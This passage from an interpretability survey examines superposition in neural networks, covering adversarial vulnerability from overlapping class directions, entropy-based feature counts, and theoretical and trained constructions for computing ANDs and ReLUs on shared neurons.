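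Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When the layer had one dimension per class, the networks learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. That comparison changes the layer's width as well as the overlap, but adding classes at a fixed width also made the networks steadily easier to attack. The formula also explains why some attacks work on several networks. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange classes similarly, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the inputs were independent.

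The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. They compared how much an attack changed the score of each uninvolved class with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, the correlation fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this fall comes from the measure, because classes at nearly right angles have little overlap for an attack to exploit. The networks with two-dimensional layers were also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%.

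Another experiment used networks with no narrow layer and 384 dimensions for ten classes. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Class directions can therefore interfere even when a layer has many more dimensions than classes.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that overlap can make a network vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence that language models store features in overlapping directions, because the experiments involve artificial tasks and image classes, and networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

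### Counting features by entropy

If superposition causes this vulnerability, adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, should reduce it. To test this prediction, Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in a layer with a sparse autoencoder. They let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation of all latents over a sample of inputs and calculated

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

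If four latents have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The researchers' measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. These results are evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, but only if F tracks the network's own features.

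F correlated strongly with the known degree of superposition in toy models (r = 0.94), but it is less reliable as an absolute count. For one early layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features (about 11 times the number of neurons), while a figure caption gives 10,000 (20 times). F can also take any value up to the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose, and a dictionary that splits one feature into several latents will inflate it. In a task with a limited number of meaningful features, however, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, except when the sparsity penalty was too weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks rather than to count their features.

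Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, some built from hand-written programs and others trained from scratch. The reversal models used about 12 effective features. When the researchers reduced the dimensions below that number, the models lost features and eventually failed, instead of storing more features than dimensions. The researchers suggest that these tasks keep most features active on every input, so overlapping features would interfere too often. If so, networks gain little from superposition on some of the most obviously rule-like tasks.

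### Features that form circles or curves

Some features may need a plane or a curve rather than a single direction. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in language models. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a "counting manifold", a curved set of activations that represents a count.

Whether such a shape involves superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles around a circle. If each day is a feature, the model stores seven features in two dimensions, and neighbouring days have an overlap of 0.62. If the day of the week is one circular feature, it takes up two dimensions and overlaps with nothing. Both descriptions fit the activations equally well.

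A circle also doesn't prove that the model uses a single circular feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto and colleagues, argues that separate features can form circles when they are correlated and a network compresses them. For example, in one of the artificial datasets that Stevinson and colleagues used, each sample has a random phase φ, and feature i of seven is active with probability p + A cos(φ + 2πi/7). Averaged over all phases, the covariance of two different features i and j is proportional to cos(2π(i − j)/7). Apart from some extra variance that is the same for every feature, the covariance matrix comes from two patterns, cos(2πi/7) and sin(2πi/7). A linear compression to two dimensions that minimises squared error keeps these two patterns, so it gives feature i the direction (cos(2πi/7), sin(2πi/7)), which spaces the seven features evenly around a circle.

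Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on this data to classify inputs rather than reconstruct them, and these networks also learned nearly identical arrangements with a fixed cyclic order. But the phase is a circular property of the data, so the circle could represent the phase, the seven features or both.

Texts that mention two days could help distinguish these possibilities. If Monday and Tuesday are separate features of equal strength, a text that mentions both should produce the sum of their directions, a vector that points halfway between them and is 1.8 times as long as either. If the model represents only a position in the week, the activation should stay on the circle. Researchers could then check whether later layers respond to the vector's length as well as its angle.

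### What a direct count would require

Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the number of features that a stated type of decoder can read to within a stated tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. A value clearly above 1 would show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Linear probes scored by R² are a poor way to detect this, because for uncorrelated features the scores cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

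In a better test, researchers would name more features than the layer has dimensions, give each feature a readout with a threshold, and check all the readouts on new text, including text in which several features occur together. Compound words are promising candidates because researchers could easily list thousands of them. The 21 compounds that Gurnee and colleagues tested show that neurons detect compounds jointly, and the language-model head has far more token directions than dimensions. But neither result gives the number of features in the hidden layers. The claim that these layers store more features than they have dimensions is therefore still an inference, though a plausible one given how many phrases, names and facts a language model can recognise.

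## Can a network compute on features that overlap?

A layer can store a feature just by keeping it readable, but to calculate a new feature it has to apply a nonlinear function, and each neuron applies that function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose two tasks share one neuron, which should supply ReLU(x₁) to the first task and ReLU(x₂) to the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the neuron receives 0 and outputs 0, so the first task gets 0 instead of 1. Interference between stored features adds error when they are read, and at a shared neuron it can also change whether the neuron fires.

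### Absolute values and inhibition

Computing an absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of every input, but gave it too few neurons for each input to have its own pair. When the inputs were rarely active, the network shared neurons among them. One recurring pattern combined lopsided weights with inhibition, in which one neuron lowers an output that another neuron has wrongly raised.

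In a made-up example of this pattern, a shared neuron receives 2x₁ + ½x₂ and passes its activation to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2. If only x₁ is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing. If only x₂ is active, at 1, the activation is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an error of only ¼. The unequal weights put most of the interference on the second output, where a second neuron can cancel it by firing when x₁ is positive and sending −4. A more negative value would also work, because a ReLU at the output turns any negative total into zero.

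The cancellation can fail when both inputs are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron's activation is 1.5, which adds 3 to the second output. The inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, and the neuron that handles negative values of x₂ adds 1, so the second output is 0 instead of 1. The pattern saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron is also used for something else.

Newgas objects that the computation in this experiment is largely trivial. The hidden layer is also narrower than the input, which makes it hard to tell computation in superposition from other kinds of compression. A better test would have many more outputs than neurons, and outputs that depend on combinations of inputs.

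### Every AND from random connections

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A layer with one neuron per AND would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of 1,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that covers the same pairs with far fewer neurons, using weights that come from random choices rather than training.

Each neuron is first connected to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 for each connection. With 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1, each neuron has about 100 inputs. Every neuron then gets a bias of −1, so it outputs ReLU(c − 1), where c is the number of its inputs that are active. This output is zero unless at least two of them are active.

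About 5,000 different pairs of inputs can make a single neuron fire, so its activation alone doesn't identify the pair. The third step therefore reads out each pair by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both of its inputs. A neuron connects to both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each average covers about 100 of the 10,000 neurons.

| Active inputs | Average reading for the pair (a, b) |
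|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a alone | 0 |
| a and one unrelated input | about 0.1 |
| Two unrelated inputs | about 0.01 |
| a and two unrelated inputs | about 0.2 |
| a, b and one unrelated input | about 1.1 |

When only a and b are active, every neuron in the group receives 2 and outputs 1, so the average is exactly 1. When a and an unrelated input are active, every neuron receives 1 from a, but only about a tenth also connect to the other input and fire. The average is then about 0.1 and varies by about 0.03 from case to case. Thresholding the average at 0.5 recovers the exact answer.

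With at most two active inputs, the chance that the threshold gives even one wrong answer is below one in 100 million. The chance is this low because the readings vary so little, even though there are about a billion ways to combine two active inputs with a readout that shares one of them. This is the clearest sense in which computation on shared neurons can be rule-like. The layer as a whole follows 499,500 simple rules exactly, although its neurons are polysemantic and every reading may contain interference. The corresponding larger network is also easy to describe, with one neuron for each AND and two nonzero input weights per neuron.

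The guarantee depends on feature sparsity. If one member of the pair and k − 1 unrelated inputs are active, the average reading is 0.1(k − 1), which reaches 0.5 at k = 6. Raising the threshold helps, because the reading is never below 1 when both members are active. At k = 11, however, the reading also averages 1 when only one member is active, so no fixed threshold can separate the two cases.

The inputs must also be Boolean (0 or 1). If two inputs each have strength 0.6, a neuron connected to both receives 1.2 and outputs 0.2. This is below the threshold, so the pair would count as absent. Features that vary continuously need a different construction.

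### What the general guarantee covers

Hänni and colleagues' general result allows any fixed number of active inputs and any error limit ε. According to Shi and colleagues, a width on the order of (log d)⁸/ε² is enough for d inputs. This grows very slowly with d, but according to the survey, (log₂ d)⁸ is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, far wider than any real layer. Even for 1,000 inputs, it is about 97 million neurons, nearly 200 times the number of input pairs.

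These figures are a poor guide to how many neurons the construction needs, since the example above works with 10,000. If at most two inputs are active and the readout only has to land on the right side of 0.5, the same probability estimate gives about 15,000 neurons for a million inputs, which form about 500 billion pairs. The general formula gives such large numbers because it covers much more demanding cases and its proof isn't designed to find the smallest width. It therefore can't be used to predict whether a real network would need more or fewer neurons than the formula gives.

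Both calculations assume that each input has its own dimension. A layer inside a language model more likely receives its inputs in superposition, so each neuron also picks up interference from the inputs it connects to. Suppose the 1,000 inputs arrive in 600 dimensions along random directions, with typical overlaps of 0.04. Two active inputs then disturb each reading by about 0.06. A neuron that adds up 100 readings has a total error of about 0.6, more than half the difference between firing and not firing. Averaging over the group reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the ReLU keeps positive errors and discards negative ones.

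Estimates of the width needed for overlapping inputs differ mainly because they describe different tasks. Shi and colleagues' table gives a width of √d, up to logarithmic factors, for making every pairwise AND of d inputs readable after one layer. For running a circuit with d features per layer through many layers, it gives d^(2/3) multiplied by the square of the number of active features. With a million inputs, and leaving out the other factors, the widths are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) quotes only the exponent 2/3 when comparing its results with Hänni and colleagues'.

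### Rounding between layers

A network that computes in several steps has to stop errors from growing. If an error of 0.05 doubled at every layer, it would exceed 0.5 after four layers, and rounding would then give the wrong answer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only correct errors.

A correcting layer first reads every feature from the noisy activations. It then writes each feature to a small random set of neurons, with a random weight of +1 or −1 for each neuron. These steps are linear, so one matrix can do both, and the layer doesn't need a separate unit for each feature. Without noise, each neuron would receive a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. Finally, the layer rounds each neuron's actual input to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

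ReLUs can do this rounding. For values between 0 and 1, the function is

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. An input of 0.2 becomes 0 and an input of 0.9 becomes 1. Similar pairs of ReLUs handle the other whole numbers.

The correction fails if the noise at a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if so many active features share the neuron that their sum falls outside −2 to 2. The first condition explains the exponent 2/3. In a layer with n neurons, each reading has an error of about 1/√n, and each feature writes to about √n neurons. Each neuron therefore receives contributions from about d/√n features. With random signs, their errors add up to about √(d/√n)/√n = √d/n^(3/4). This total is small only if n is larger than about d^(2/3).

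Correction also requires a gap between the values that mean "absent" and those that mean "present". Hänni and colleagues give a counterexample with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that can each take any value from −1 to 1. One feature is present when x₁ is above zero, and the other when x₂ is above zero. A linear readout with a threshold at zero classifies each feature perfectly. But some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold on either side, and a layer with finite weights cannot send them to clearly different outputs. As a result, no single layer can make the AND of the two features separable by a threshold, so perfectly readable features can still be unsuitable for the next rule-like step.

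A network can imitate very deep circuits on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs if it applies correction after every step. Shi and colleagues caution that the supporting argument is a proof sketch with draft material. The result also concerns networks designed to include correcting layers, and it gives no reason to expect that training would produce them.

Adler and Shavit use a different method to get exact answers. They give each output a random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to the whole set. When both inputs are active, each neuron in the set receives 2, and a bias of −1 reduces this to 1. The network then averages over the set, writes the results into a new overlapping code and applies a threshold to remove the remaining noise. This works well when each input contributes to few outputs. An input that contributes to many would activate too many sets, so Adler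 and Shavit handle such inputs separately, with random codes for the inputs instead of the outputs. Because the final values are exact, errors don't accumulate when one such block feeds another.

### Many small networks in one

Logical gates are a narrow class of calculations, but *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) proposes that a large network could hold many small networks of any kind, provided only a few are active on any one input. Each small network gets its own randomly chosen subspace of the large network's residual stream. The large network also spreads several copies of each small network's neurons among its own neurons and averages the copies to recover the original activation.

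Interference arises in two ways. The subspaces overlap, so an inactive small network receives a weak signal from the active ones. The small networks also share neurons, so some copies give a wrong value when two networks that share them are active together. Averaging over the copies corrects most of these errors. The main limit is the overlap between subspaces, which implies that the large network needs on the order of kTp parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to hold T small networks with p parameters each when k of them are active at once. The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

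A large network might have 10,000 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, while each small network has 10 neurons per layer and 10 dimensions, with ten small networks active at once. If the small networks shared no neurons or dimensions, 1,000 would fit. The leading formula, 10,000 × 10,000/(10 × 10 × 10), gives 100,000. But the full error estimate also includes the logarithm of the width and the amount of noise the small networks can tolerate. If they tolerate noise of 0.1 and the unstated constants equal 1, the number falls to about 110. This is fewer than the 1,000 that fit without sharing, so the formula does not show that superposition would help at this size.

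Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) report in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that the original argument also miscalculated the errors for networks with several layers, and that the errors in that construction grow too quickly. In their replacement, each small network uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects this to be roughly true of any construction that computes in superposition over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* attributes the largest remaining error to signals leaking from active circuits into inactive ones.

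A network can limit this leak by storing an indicator of whether each circuit should be active. In a discussion of a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, one of the researchers explains that each indicator occupies six pairs of neurons. More pairs would average out more noise, but at the given width some circuits would have to share more than one neuron, and the error calculations assume that no two circuits do.

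Even if a trained network worked this way, its parts would not have to be rules. The Apollo Research construction only requires the small networks to be rarely active and tolerate some noise. Each could be as dense and hard to describe within its own subspace as any other small network. The strong hypothesis about rule-like steps could therefore be false even if a dense network is a compressed version of a much larger, sparsely active one.

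### How many outputs the weights allow

Counting the possible tasks gives a limit on how much calculation a network can hold. Suppose a network must output the ANDs of a million pairs, chosen from 100,000 inputs and listed in a set order. Each output could be any of about five billion pairs, so specifying one takes about 32 bits and specifying the whole task takes about 32 million. If one architecture must handle every such task and only its parameters change, then for almost all of the tasks the parameters must contain about 32 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is four million parameters, which would fill a single square matrix for about 2,000 neurons.

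Adler and Shavit prove that, in general, computing m′ outputs takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons, assuming a fixed number of bits per parameter and a small number of square layers. Their construction for pairwise ANDs with at most two active inputs comes close to this bound, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute in these tasks grows at most like n²/log n for n neurons.

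The bound also applies to networks that make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit allow errors on any fixed fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Their proof uses one test input for each AND, with only that AND's two inputs active. Random pairs of active inputs would not work, because most of the required ANDs would usually be 0 and a network that always output zeros could score well without any parameters.

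The bound means that no method can describe the network in fewer than m′ log m′ bits and still handle the whole family of tasks. This limit applies to removing weights, storing them less precisely and training a smaller model to imitate the original. In a sparsified model, the positions of the remaining weights count towards this bit count because they carry information.

The bound does not rule out a larger network with sparse weights. In the example with a million outputs, such a network could have a million neurons with two nonzero input weights each. Specifying which of the 100,000 inputs a weight connects to takes about 17 bits, so describing the network takes about 33 million bits, almost the same as the minimum. A dense network could in principle hold the same information in far fewer neurons. The idea of a larger sparse network inside a smaller dense one is therefore coherent, but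 for such tasks the sparse network can have only about the square of the dense network's number of neurons, not exponentially more.

The bound also sets no minimum for any particular function in the family, as Adler and Shavit state, because a function with a regular pattern may have a short description. The AND of every pair is an example. For the 500 billion pairs of a million inputs, the random construction needs about 15,000 neurons, while √(m′ log m′) would be over four million. The two figures don't conflict, because "all pairs" is a single task, and the choice of which readout belongs to which pair is made outside the 15,000 neurons. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the counting argument gives no bound for this task, since there is only one way to choose every pair.

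A trained language model is also a single function, but Adler and Shavit suggest that a similar argument might apply to its architecture, which has to be able to learn many different functions from different texts. They consider random rearrangements of a training corpus of r words. If training on sufficiently different rearrangements always produced clearly different models, which they do not prove, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits.

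The upper bound also depends on how many inputs can be active at once. If v of the m inputs can be active, Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log m. For ten active inputs, v2ᵛ alone is 10,240. Without any limit on the number of active inputs, even a modest amount of superposition in a single layer that computes pairwise ANDs would disprove the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption in the theory of computation. This kind of sharing therefore probably requires sparse activity.

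### Readable ANDs in random networks

The AND construction uses random connections made with a chosen probability, and a bias of −1. Hänni and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, shows that random networks can make every pairwise AND readable without this design. The proof uses normally distributed weights and no bias, but the idea is easier to follow if each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

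A readout can compute the AND of a and b by averaging the activations of all the neurons, with a minus sign on those whose weights from a and b have opposite signs. If only a and b are active, a neuron outputs 2 if both weights are positive and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the neurons have two positive weights, so the average is 1/2. If a and an unrelated input are active instead, the weight from b doesn't affect a neuron's activation, so positive and negative contributions are equally likely and the average is close to zero.

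When its output is doubled so that it equals 1 if both members of a pair are active, a random layer of 10,000 neurons has a typical error of about 0.02 with two active inputs. The designed layer output about 0.1 when only one member of the pair was active, so the random layer is more accurate in that case. However, the random layer uses all 10,000 neurons to compute each AND, while the designed layer uses about 100.

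Even a perfect readout of an AND is therefore poor evidence that a trained network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that the proof builds its readouts from the known weights and does not guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find them. Still, running the same probe on a network with random weights is a natural control, because a similar score there would mean that the trained network's score may not depend on training.

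Better evidence would come from the next layer. If the network uses the AND of a and b, some later neuron should respond to the combination of activations that carries it and apply something like a threshold to the result. Changing the activations along that combination should then make the network behave as though the AND had switched on or off, while the readings of a and b stay the same.

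## Does training produce computation in superposition?

A layer with designed weights can compute more functions than it has neurons. Training adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, so it may produce quite different weights. To find out, several researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined the resulting weights.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

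Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with only 50 ReLU neurons. They built it as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts. Each input fᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. It enters a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along its own random direction of length one, and the network reads output i along the same direction. Since the stream already contains fᵢ, the target for output i is fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ), so the hidden layer only has to add the ReLU.

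A network that doesn't share neurons between inputs could give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, it is positive half the time. Its squared error averages 1/3 when it is positive and is zero otherwise, so its expected squared error is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, this naive solution has an error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

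The trained network did better, and it used a combination of neurons for each input. Braun and colleagues hesitated to call this "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution might not depend on sparse inputs as much as it should. Their experiments did not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

### The residual path changes the task

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Bhagat and colleagues, traces the advantage to the residual stream. Suppose the directions of inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03. When input 1 has the value 1, the stream alone adds 0.03 to output 2, whose target is 0, so the hidden layer has to subtract 0.03. Across all the inputs, the hidden layer's real target is

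y = ReLU(f) + Mf

The entry of the matrix M for two different inputs is minus the overlap of their directions, and its diagonal is zero.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer on this target, which let them choose M freely. They reproduced the original results with the original model's M, and a random M also beat the naive solution. With M = 0, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. They then varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08 and found the lowest error near 0.03. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√1000, or 0.032, so the original model was almost exactly at the best setting. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions after seeing that the trained network beat the baseline there, so the match was not entirely luck.

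Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing had only helped training find a good solution that also works without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it with M = 0. Its error immediately returned to the naive level.

Without mixing, sharing neurons cannot beat the naive solution if inputs are so rare that they almost always occur alone. Suppose one input is active at a time, with the value 1, and each column of a table lists the 100 outputs for one of the 100 inputs. The table should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But every response passes through 50 neurons, so the columns all lie in one 50-dimensional space, and the total squared error is at least 50. The naive solution already achieves this minimum, with 50 correct columns and 50 columns of zeros.

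With mixing, the table should be I + M, where I is the table with ones on its diagonal. M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a network that keeps the 50 most stretched directions loses less than half of the total. For a random symmetric M with entries of typical size σ, a rough estimate of the error per active input is

0.083 − 1.4σ + 25σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0.028, close to the best setting in the sweep. The estimate assumes that the network finds the best possible table and outputs nothing for negative inputs. The trained weights are roughly consistent with this. The neurons read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions that M stretches. Most of their input weights are positive or zero, so a negative input on its own activates few of them.

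Shi and colleagues point out that the experiments' curves come from single runs, without error bars. The 0.083 baseline applies only to the target without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate how well an adjusted naive solution would do with mixing. They also built a solution by hand from a factorisation of M. Its error rose and fell with σ much as the trained network's did, but never got as low, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. None of these gaps restores support for the original claim, which requires an advantage at M = 0.

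### Fourth-power loss produces a shared code

Heimersheim, who co-wrote both earlier papers, returned to the problem with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual path, so the target was exactly ReLU(f), and made each input active 2% of the time. When they trained the network with squared error, it again computed ReLU for only half the inputs. Training on the average fourth power of the error instead produced a network that computed ReLU about equally well for all 100 inputs.

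The limit on overlapping directions explains much of the difference. Suppose an active input of strength 1 produces t on its own output. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, it must on average also leak into the other 99 outputs, and the squares of those leaks add up to at least t². The total squared error is then at least

(1 − t)² + t²

which is never below 1/2, the average for the naive solution. Sharing can at best tie, and inputs that are active together probably tip the balance towards the naive solution, where they cannot disturb each other.

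If the leaks are evenly spread, the total fourth-power error is

(1 − t)⁴ + t⁴/99

This is lowest at t = 0.82, where it is about 0.006, while the naive solution still averages 1/2. Because errors are raised to the fourth power, many small leaks add almost nothing to the loss, while a complete miss still adds a lot. The trained network's outputs were 0.81 times their correct values, very close to the estimated 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also attribute the shrinkage to leakage.

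Exponents from 2.5 to 8, not only four, spread the error almost evenly across inputs. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the error's standard deviation across inputs by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the inputs have no error and the other half have equal errors. Squared error gave 0.999, and exponents from 2.5 to 8 gave between 0.028 and 0.046, with little variation across ten seeds.

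The weights into the hidden layer fall into two clearly separated groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input has large weights to between 5 and 7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 inputs. Most pairs of inputs share one neuron or none. The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them.

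To test whether the codewords identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword, for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length. The largest output always belonged to the second input, so the network identifies an input by which neurons fire, not by how strongly they fire. This is causal evidence for the code, although the test checks only which output is largest, not whether its value is right.

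They then replaced the trained weights with an approximation that has only three adjustable numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it and one for the scale of the pseudoinverse.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers with the trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers with the best designed codewords | 1.12 |
| Three numbers with random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
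| Half the inputs served, a constant added to the other outputs | 26 |
| Half the inputs served, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

A complete description needs the codewords as well as the three numbers. But the designed codewords did as well as the trained ones, so it is enough to say that each input gets five neurons, every neuron is used equally often and the overlaps are small. That is far shorter than a list of the network's 10,000 weights. The remaining 13% of the loss comes from variation among the individual weights, which the researchers only partly understand. They also trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons and found a similarly even spread of error, but did not check whether the network used the same kind of code.

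This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. The computation is simple to state and uses few neurons for each input, but it is not fully rule-like, because its outputs vary continuously and rounding cannot remove their errors.

A network trained on a task with discrete answers learned a similar code. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network to indicate which few items of a large vocabulary are active. A Bloom filter is a data structure that marks several positions for each item in a set and tests for an item by checking whether all its positions are marked. The network seems to work in much the same way, with a sparse binary pattern for each item, though Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of it. In *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, by contrast, a network trained to recognise valid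 pairs of first and last names only partly used the hand-designed mechanism.

### A dense circuit for AND

A network can share neurons among computations without using a sparse code. Newgas trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs (4,950 pairs), usually with 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni and colleagues, gives a theoretical construction for this task that connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs. Newgas's trained network instead connected every neuron to every input and used every neuron for every output.

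Each neuron's input weights take one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which value. For any pair of inputs, a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows what a neuron in each group outputs if it has a bias of 0.05 and no other input is active.

| Active inputs | Both weights positive (56% of neurons) | Only a's weight positive (19%) | Only b's weight positive (19%) | Both weights negative (6%) | Reading for a AND b |
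|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reading adds the averages of the two outer groups, subtracts the averages of the two mixed groups and multiplies the result by four. When only a is active, the neurons with two positive weights respond, but the mixed neurons with a positive weight from a respond equally, so the two responses cancel. When b is also active, its negative weight turns those mixed neurons off, and the response of the neurons with two positive weights remains.

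Unrelated inputs do not bias the reading when a or b is absent, for the same reason as in a network with random weights. When a and b are both active, one unrelated input raises the average reading only from 1 to 1.05, but two lower it to about 0.7 and three to about 0.6. Random variation adds a typical error of at most about 0.12 with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. A threshold at 0.5 would therefore nearly always give the right answer under the conditions Newgas trained on, but these weights would become unreliable as more inputs became active.

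Newgas calculates that the dense circuit has less error than the sparse construction when few inputs are active. Each neuron picks up more noise because it is connected to every input, but the readout can average over far more neurons. Weight decay also favors spreading a computation over many small weights. Some of the trained networks had enough neurons to compute each AND in a separate neuron, and training still produced the dense circuit.

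This circuit does well on most of the tests for rule-like computation. Its rule is short, and rounding recovers exact answers when few inputs are active. Yet no small group of neurons computes any particular AND. Even when both inputs are active, a neuron in the largest group supplies less than 0.2% of the reading, so removing neurons one at a time would reveal almost nothing. Newgas argues that such circuits challenge the common assumption that researchers can find a circuit by selecting a sparse subset of a network's connections.

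It is less clear how much of this structure came from training. When Newgas froze a random first layer and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the error by only a constant factor. The readout also has about 10 million weights, compared with 100,000 in the first layer, so most of the information about which neurons serve which pair is outside the hidden layer. Newgas therefore suggests that this may be another case of a random layer making logical functions readable. The rules would then be mainly in the readout, which stands in for whatever later layers would need.

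### Codes that the network did not need

Sharing can also appear when a network has more neurons than it needs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs were active in at least one of eight pairs. They then looked for patterns in the signs of its weights.

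The two inputs of each pair have positive weights to nearly the same set of neurons that raise the output. Adler and colleagues call this set a feature channel code. For example, inputs 3 and 11 are a pair and share six neurons. One of these, neuron 4, also responds to three other pairs, so its activation alone does not show which pair is present. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair and share only two neurons, so together they produce a much weaker signal than inputs 3 and 11. Other neurons lower the output when one member of a pair is active without the other.

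These patterns are enough to recover the task from the weights alone. The researchers ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated best with its own. This almost always recovered the full list of pairs when the network had seen enough training data to generalise well. The method uses no activations, so the result does not depend on a chosen sample of inputs.

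A similar test shows how much the codes leave out. Adler and colleagues trained a network to detect runs of four consecutive ones in a string of 128 bits, then tried to locate the runs using only the codes and the activations of the neurons that raise the output. This method found the exact set of positions on 83% of inputs. When it only had to detect whether a run was present, it gave a false alarm on 6.8% of inputs without one, compared with 0.7% for the network itself.

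But the network with eight pairs does not compute in superposition, because it could have given each pair its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because these far outnumber separate ones, but they have not proved this. They also trained networks on ANDs of four inputs, increasing the number of ANDs until performance dropped. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began roughly when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, and they acknowledge that they did not really achieve superposition.

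A count of the weights explains this limit. About half the neurons raise the output, and about half of each one's 32 input weights are positive. Each use of a neuron in a code takes four positive weights, so n neurons can supply about

(n/2 × 16)/4 = 2n

uses. With k ANDs, each gets about 2n/k neurons, or two when k = n. Errors began when the average fell to about that level. ANDs of two inputs need fewer positive weights and can share more of them, and networks trained on them could handle many more ANDs.

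### What the outcome depends on

Training on squared error can still produce shared dimensions, as it did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where a ReLU after the readout removes negative interference. The networks trained to compute 100 ReLUs have no ReLU after their output weights, so negative interference counts as error too. A small difference in architecture can therefore determine whether the same loss favors sharing.

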